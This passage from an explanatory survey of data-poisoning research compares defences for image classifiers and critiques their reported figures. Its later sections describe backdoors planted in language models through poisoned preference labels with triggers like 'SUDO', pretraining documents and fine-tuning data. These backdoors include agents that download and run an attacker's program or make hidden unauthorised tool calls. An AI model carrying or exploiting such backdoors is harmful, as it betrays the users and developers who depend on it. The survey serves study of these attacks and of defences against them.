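Pan and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned samples removed, followed by the attack success rate after retraining.

| Method | Patch, 5% poison | Blended image, 5% | WaNet, 10% | ISSBA, 1% | Narcissus (clean-label), 0.05% |
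|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | 96.9%, 34.8% | 99.8%, 6.6% | 1.0%, 100% | 80.2%, 14.0% | 0%, 99.8% |
| Beatrix | 93.8%, 55.6% | 67.9%, 94.9% | 82.2%, 2.1% | 73.4%, 17.0% | 12.0%, 90.4% |
| Confusion training | 99.0%, 3.4% | 98.1%, 31.3% | 95.8%, 0.5% | 96.6%, 1.1% | 0%, 100% |
| ASSET | 99.5%, 2.7% | 100%, 0.4% | 90.7%, 1.9% | 95.6%, 1.6% | 92.0%, 9.7% |

Beatrix removed 93.8% of the patch poison, but the 155 poisoned images it missed were enough for the attack to succeed more than half the time. Only ASSET found most of the 25 images poisoned by Narcissus.

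The exact ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. SPECTRE removed 1.0% of the WaNet poison in these tests and 88.7% in those of Qi and colleagues, although both used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. The papers that introduced SPECTRE, confusion training and ASSET each reported that their own method was best.

Poisoned samples are harder to find when developers adapt a pretrained network, because its representations separate them less clearly from clean samples. When Pan and colleagues retrained only the last layer on data in which 20% of the samples were poisoned with a blended trigger, confusion training found none of the poisoned samples and ASSET found 99.2%.

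Researchers are still looking for other signals. TellTale, which Luo and colleagues mention, distinguishes samples by their trajectories. Abbasi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many classical data-cleaning methods still struggle with triggers that change from image to image. That criticism applies more to the older filters than to confusion training, which removed all the ISSBA poison and 99.8% of the input-aware poison from CIFAR-10.

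### LABOR: comparing labels with clusters

The methods so far look for traces of the trigger in a network. Luo and colleagues instead look for the contradiction between content and label, which every dirty-label sample contains. Their method, LABOR, adds a small amount of human checking:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Group the same samples without their labels, into as many clusters as there are classes. For images, LABOR uses MoCo, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture. For other data, it uses k-means.
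3. Have a person look at a few samples from each cluster and name the cluster after the majority.
4. Remove every sample for which the cluster's name differs from the classifier's answer.

An image of a truck with a white square added and the label "airplane" still looks like a truck. The backdoored classifier classifies it as an airplane, but the clustering groups it with other trucks, so LABOR removes it. The curator needs neither trusted clean data nor an estimate of the poisoning rate.

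If a share $p$ of a cluster belongs to its main class and the person looks at $n$ random samples, the chance that most of them show that class is

$$P_{\text{tagging}}=\sum_{k=\lceil (n+1)/2\rceil}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

For $p=0.8$ and $n=15$, the probability that the main class forms a majority of the sample, meaning at least eight of the 15, is 99.6%. Ten clusters require 150 judgements, and the chance of a correct majority in all ten is about 96%. The chance of naming all ten correctly is higher, because the main class can be the most common in a sample without reaching eight.

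Luo and colleagues also tested 200 classes from ImageNet, where the clustering accuracy was about 70%. With 15 samples per cluster, a person would have to check 3,000 images, and in about 10 of the 200 clusters, fewer than half of the sampled images would belong to the correct class. The formula assumes that all clusters are equally pure, but similar classes such as cats and dogs are probably harder to separate.

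The table shows the main experiments. An arrow separates the result before cleaning from the result after retraining.

| Data and attack | Poisoned samples | Samples removed | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, white square | 500 | 5,253 | 99.67% → 11.70% | 93.01% → 92.70% |
| CIFAR-10, partial backdoor | 250 | 4,675 | 97.75% → 12.24% | 93.32% → 90.88% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 5,000 | 5,327 | 99.32% → 10.13% | 93.98% → 93.07% |
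| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 5,000 | 4,732 | 61.84% → 9.61% | 93.87% → 93.28% |
| MNIST, white square | 600 | 6,128 | 99.96% → 10.27% | 99.78% → 99.10% |
| ImageNet (200 classes), ISSBA | 10,000 | 28,579 | 93.27% → 12.35% | 85.07% → 83.69% |
| COVID-CT lung scans, white square | 10 | 29 | 87.63% → 9.71% | 91.20% → 89.57% |
| Spoken digits, background noise | 1,000 | 1,473 | 99.16% → 10.35% | 86.43% → 86.27% |
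| Film reviews, added words | 250 | 576 | 92.59% → 7.83% | 90.26% → 88.57% |
| Consumer complaints, added words | 3,000 | 6,389 | 99.59% → 14.83% | 79.57% → 79.30% |
| CIC-IDS2017 network traffic | 21,630 | 37,835 | 85.64% → 6.14% | 95.36% → 94.96% |

In the lung-scan test, the attackers relabelled scans of patients without COVID-19 as positive. For the network traffic, they chose attack records with low values for three features, including the maximum packet length, and labelled them harmless. LABOR also handled several triggers at once, whether they shared a target label or had separate ones. In these tests, no trigger worked more than 11.70% of the time.

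These results support Luo and colleagues' claim that the method does not depend on one kind of trigger or data. Their comparison with other defences is less informative. The WaNet attack still succeeded 88.73% of the time after Neural Cleanse and 83.67% after STRIP, but the original WaNet experiments had already shown that both defences fail against this attack. Luo and colleagues did not run SPECTRE, confusion training or ASSET on the same data.

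### Whether the removal counts fit the clustering

At least 4,753 (about 90%) of the 5,253 images that LABOR removed from CIFAR-10 in the white-square test were clean. On ImageNet, it removed at least 18,579 clean images, more than a fifth of the clean total. Average accuracy fell only slightly, so a developer with plenty of data might accept the loss of clean images. But the filter tends to remove unusual examples of a class, and average accuracy may not show how this affects the model's performance on such examples.

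What is surprising is that LABOR didn't remove more. On CIFAR-10, the clustering accuracy was 82.5%, so it should put

$$(1-0.825)\times 50{,}000=8{,}750$$

images in the wrong cluster. A classifier that has learned nearly all the training labels would disagree with the clustering on almost all of these.

| Data | Clustering accuracy | Samples expected in the wrong cluster | Samples removed, including poison |
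|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, white square | 82.5% | 8,750 | 5,253 |
| MNIST | 82.5% | 10,500 | 6,128 |
| Film reviews | 86.4% | 3,400 | 576 |
| Consumer complaints | 78.3% | 21,900 | 6,389 |
| ImageNet (200 classes) | 70.0% | 30,000 | 28,579 |

LABOR would keep any samples on which the classifier and the clustering made the same mistake, but shared mistakes can't explain the MNIST result. The classifier was right 99.78% of the time and the clustering 82.5%, so they must disagree on at least 17.3% of the images, or about 10,400. Luo and colleagues may have measured clustering accuracy on other data, or corrected some of the clusters afterwards. They mention "iterative adjustment" with human feedback but do not report how many samples it affected.

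The WaNet result is also hard to reconcile with the white-square test. The WaNet test used ten times as many poisoned images, yet LABOR removed only 74 more images. If the clustering had again led LABOR to remove about 4,750 clean images, it would have removed only about 580 of the 5,000 warped ones. The remaining 4,400 should have been more than enough to plant the backdoor again, but the attack's success rate fell to 10.13%. Repeating the tests independently, and counting clean and poisoned removals separately, would show which of these figures is wrong.

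### What a remaining success rate of 10% means

Luo and colleagues compare a success rate near 10% to random guessing, which is the wrong baseline for a network that classifies 93% of clean images correctly. On images outside the target class, such a network's success rate should be about 1%. Qi and colleagues measured 0.8% for a patch and 1.0% for WaNet after confusion training.

A rate near 10% can still be harmless if the count includes images from the target class (section 1). Luo and colleagues' result on film reviews suggests that they did not count this way. The reviews have only two classes, so a clean model would have scored about 50% if the target class were included, but the reported rate was 7.83%. If they counted only reviews from the other class, that rate is no higher than the model's ordinary error and gives no sign of a surviving backdoor.

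Under the same rule, the CIFAR-10 result would be less reassuring, because a rate of 11.70% would mean that about 1,050 of 9,000 stamped images were still classified as airplanes, compared with about 70 at a rate of 0.8%. The partial backdoor supports this reading. Its success rate concerns automobiles, so real airplanes can't have raised it to 12.24%. On ImageNet, including one target class out of 200 would account for only half a percentage point of the 12.35%. So some of the backdoors probably survived in a weak form.

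A few missed images could be the reason. If the clustering spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 10 of the 500 stamped images land in the "airplane" cluster and stay in the data. A success rate of 11.70% may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Ten independent attempts would give about a 71% chance of at least one success ($1-0.883^{10}$).

### Poison that the clusters do not expose

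LABOR does not detect clean-label poison because a bird image stamped with a trigger and labelled "bird" still belongs in the "bird" cluster. Luo and colleagues recommend using ASSET alongside it, although this would require about 1,000 clean samples and remove one of LABOR's main advantages. They argue that the combination is still worthwhile because ASSET alone fails against variants of partial backdoors.

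The clustering can also miss mislabelled samples if the source and target classes look alike. It is more likely to confuse a dog with a cat than an automobile with an airplane, the pair used in the partial-backdoor test. Dey and Islam's filter against label-only attacks had the same weakness.

The method can also miss poisoned samples because it compares the clusters with the classifier's answer instead of the supplied label. If the classifier hasn't learned a sample's false label, its answer may match the cluster, and the sample stays in the data. A different network might learn that label later, which matters for a data set that many developers will reuse. Comparing the clusters with the supplied labels would avoid this and make the first training run unnecessary.

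Luo and colleagues argue that a trigger can't affect the clustering, since the clustering never uses the labels. Pan and colleagues' experiments show that a network trained without labels can also acquire a backdoor. They altered 1% of an unlabelled CIFAR-10 set with an attack called CTRL, trained a network on it with a later version of MoCo, and fitted a final layer with clean labels. The network assigned 56.3% of triggered images to the target class. An attacker who expected LABOR might combine such poison with mislabelled samples, so that the trigger places those samples in the target class's cluster. Luo and colleagues did not test this attack.

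## From 2023: paid labels and poisoned text in language models

Language models write text instead of choosing from a list of classes, and most of their training data has no labels. Developers train a chatbot in three main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns from sample requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same request, and the model learns to write the kind they prefer.

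Ordinary dirty-label poisoning also works in fine-tuning when the sample requests are classification tasks. For example, the attacker in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) inserts the name "James Bond" into positive texts and labels them negative. Most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, so the closest equivalent to a wrong label is a false preference. A paid rater can mark the harmful answer as the better one whenever a trigger word appears.

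### Raters who prefer the harmful answer

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated this attack on about 42,500 comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. For each comparison, one rater had written the prompt and then picked the less harmful of two answers, so a dishonest rater would control both the trigger and the label, unlike someone who only labels photographs. The simulated rater adds "SUDO" to the end of a prompt and picks the more harmful answer.

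Preference training often starts with a reward model, which learns to give each answer a score $r$. The probability it assigns to the rater's choice is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}},$$

and the loss is $-\log p$. This is the softmax calculation from section 2 with two classes. If the harmless answer scores 2 points higher, a correct label pushes the scores further apart with a force of 0.12. A flipped label pushes the other way with a force of 0.88, about seven times as hard.

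Altering 0.5% of the comparisons (212) was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the prompt contained the trigger, the model gave the harmless answer the higher score only 44% of the time, down from 75%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model only slightly favoured harmful answers. With 10% of the comparisons altered, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 27%, down from its normal 73%. Accuracy without the trigger did not fall.

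To reach the chatbot, the backdoor must survive another step, in which the language model writes its own answers and learns from the reward model's scores. The rater can't choose or mislabel those answers. Rando and Tramèr found that the backdoor survived this step if about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were false, and that it then worked on topics the poisoned prompts had not covered. With 3%, it worked only if they ran the step twice or if all the poisoned prompts were about murder, and in the latter case it carried over poorly to other topics. They say 5% may be impractical. That is a lot for one rater to mislabel, but an annotation firm that supplies much of the data could do it.

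False preferences are hard to spot because honest raters often disagree. A reward model trained on clean data disagreed with 27% of the test labels. At that rate, it would disagree with about 11,000 of the training comparisons, so 212 false ones would hardly stand out. Someone might notice "SUDO" at the end of hundreds of prompts, but six other triggers also worked on the reward model, including a single dollar sign. *GREAT* (2025) studies triggers based on emotional tone, such as anger, instead of a fixed word. Rando and Tramèr mention, as one precaution, having one person write the prompt and another compare the answers.

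**Training without a reward model.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO), now a popular method, trains the language model on the comparisons directly. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested whether a careful choice of comparisons makes poisoning easier. They trained a model on the clean data and found the comparisons where it most strongly favoured the rater's choice. They then added a trigger to those prompts and swapped the labels. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned model's answers from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for the model Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data:

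| Comparisons altered | Chosen at random | Chosen with the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

About 212 selected comparisons did as much damage as 1,700 random ones. But selecting them requires the whole data set and a cleanly trained model, and a rater normally has neither. The most effective comparisons for Llama 2 also had almost no overlap with those for the two other models tested. With random selection, the attacker had to poison 4–5% of the data for DPO, about the same as for the older method. Without a trigger, the attacker had to flip the labels on about 25% of the data, even when selecting which ones to flip.

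Filters borrowed from image classification mostly failed. With 5% of the data poisoned, spectral signatures did not separate the poisoned comparisons from the clean ones, and removing the comparisons with the highest loss missed most of the poison. Removing those with the lowest loss caught 60% of the selected poisoned comparisons but did poorly against randomly chosen ones.

Newer work looks for defences designed for preference data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses attacks that only flip labels, using a simplified form of DPO in which a flip changes the training gradient by an amount that does not depend on what the model has learned so far. The reward-model formula above is similar, because a flip replaces a push of $1-p$ in one direction with a push of $p$ in the other, a total change of 1 for any $p$. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under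 Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses this property to calculate before training how much effect each flip could have, then removes or down-weights comparisons.

### Safety filters

Many chatbots have a separate safety filter that classifies requests or answers as harmful or harmless, so a false label means the same thing as in the image experiments. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training data for models that judge toxicity. The models then classified toxic prompts as non-toxic 89% of the time. Merging models by combining their parameters reduced the backdoors' success rate to nearly zero.

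Few individual raters would control 10% of a data set. Bowers, Ali and colleagues found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) that a small number of poisoned examples could plant a backdoor in one kind of safety filter, and that the number needed did not grow with the size of the training set. However, the backdoor tended to make the filter less robust in some conditions, which might expose the attack.

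### A share of the data or a number of samples

Adding clean training data makes a model safer if an attack needs a fixed share of the data, because the attacker has to supply more poison, but it gives little protection if the attack needs only a fixed number of samples. About 50 photographs among 600,000 were enough for the sunglasses backdoor of 2017, but that experiment used only one size of data set, so it doesn't show whether a larger one would have required more poison.

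Language models reopened the question of how much poison an attack needs, because their pretraining sets are so large. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) measured poison as a share of the pretraining data and found that 0.1% could plant several kinds of behaviour, while 0.001% was enough to make a model write gibberish.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of each document, so a poisoned document has no separate label that could contradict its content. Results on pretraining therefore apply to dirty-label poisoning only by analogy.

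Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the question directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Larger models received more clean text, usually 20 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. This was meant to plant a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

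To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text of $T$ tokens is:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

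With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training text would take about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

A second experiment continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, using a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

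The calculation in section 2 suggests why the number of poisoned samples matters. Clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poisoned samples. Clean data that directly counteracts the poison, such as cover samples, should have more effect.

This matters for the fine-tuning test by Souly and colleagues, which is closer to dirty-label poisoning because the attacker supplies wrong answers to requests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse the others. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the number of poisoned samples needed. But the added samples were harmless requests, and the number of correctly refused harmful requests always equalled the number of poisoned ones. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if a developer added many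 more refusals.

Poison affects a model's general quality differently. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text is approximately $C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and its training. They did not test a backdoor, but their result suggests that a fixed number of bad documents could become less noticeable in a larger data set, even if the backdoor remained as strong.

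In its summary of the 250-document study, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive a realistic version of the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

### A backdoor that survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere tested a more dangerous backdoor and whether it survived later training on clean data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent whose output a computer runs as commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's address.

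One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might appear in an ordinary request from a user at that company. The most effective poisoned documents stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent worked much less well. The table shows the results for the prose documents after all the later training:

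| Model size | File path, any of 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% figure counts a prompt as a success if the agent produces the command in any of 32 tries. This measure suits an attacker who has many chances, but the single-try rate of 50.9% is closer to the attack success rates in earlier sections. The rare string succeeded 1.8% of the time on a single try and 10.5% of the time over 32 tries. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, the 32-try rate would be about $1-0.982^{32}\approx 44\%$, so the string worked on only some prompts.

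The later training did not remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, success over 32 tries was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training, and 92.7% after a final stage that rewarded correct commands. The poisoned models performed about as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks and almost never produced the attacker's command without the trigger.

These results do not support a fixed requirement of 250 documents for every backdoor. Hu and colleagues tried 250 at all three model sizes, and the attack never succeeded. Their other tests with smaller amounts of poison mostly used the rare string:

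| Model size | Training text | Poisoned documents | Share of text | Success in any of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

Neither the share nor the number explains this pattern. Much of the variation may be chance, since each row comes from a single training run, and three runs of the largest model at 0.1% ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

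Document length also complicates the comparison with the 2025 study, because Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens. Their 2,500 documents contain slightly more text than the 250 that produced gibberish in the 2025 study, yet they planted only a very weak backdoor. A more complex behaviour that has to survive later training probably needs more poison, but these experiments don't show whether the amount needed grows with the size of the data set.

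The 92.7% result required roughly 500,000 documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) concludes that outsiders can get poisoned text into web-scale training data in practical amounts, and that languages with less text online may be especially vulnerable. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that the timed Wikipedia edits described in section 6 could poison up to about 0.27% of one common pretraining set.

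### Poisoned fine-tuning data for agents

A supplier of fine-tuning data can poison a model more directly, because these data sets are smaller and teach the model how to act. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report on coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned data sets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can both lead an agent to run malicious code. Only the first is data poisoning, and a buyer who checks the training data would not find a backdoor that was already in the checkpoint.

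*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that harmless later training can strengthen a hidden backdoor. In the paper's attack, the model makes unauthorised tool calls that look like normal work. The safety filter Llama Guard 3 flagged 13 of 409 training transcripts, but none of the 13 contained such a call. A language model prompted to act as an auditor flagged 22 transcripts, one of which did. According to the paper, a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably catch them.

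Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, for example by asking a person to approve risky ones. Such checks work even when the defender does not know the trigger, or when the trigger is an ordinary file path that the defender cannot remove from users' requests.
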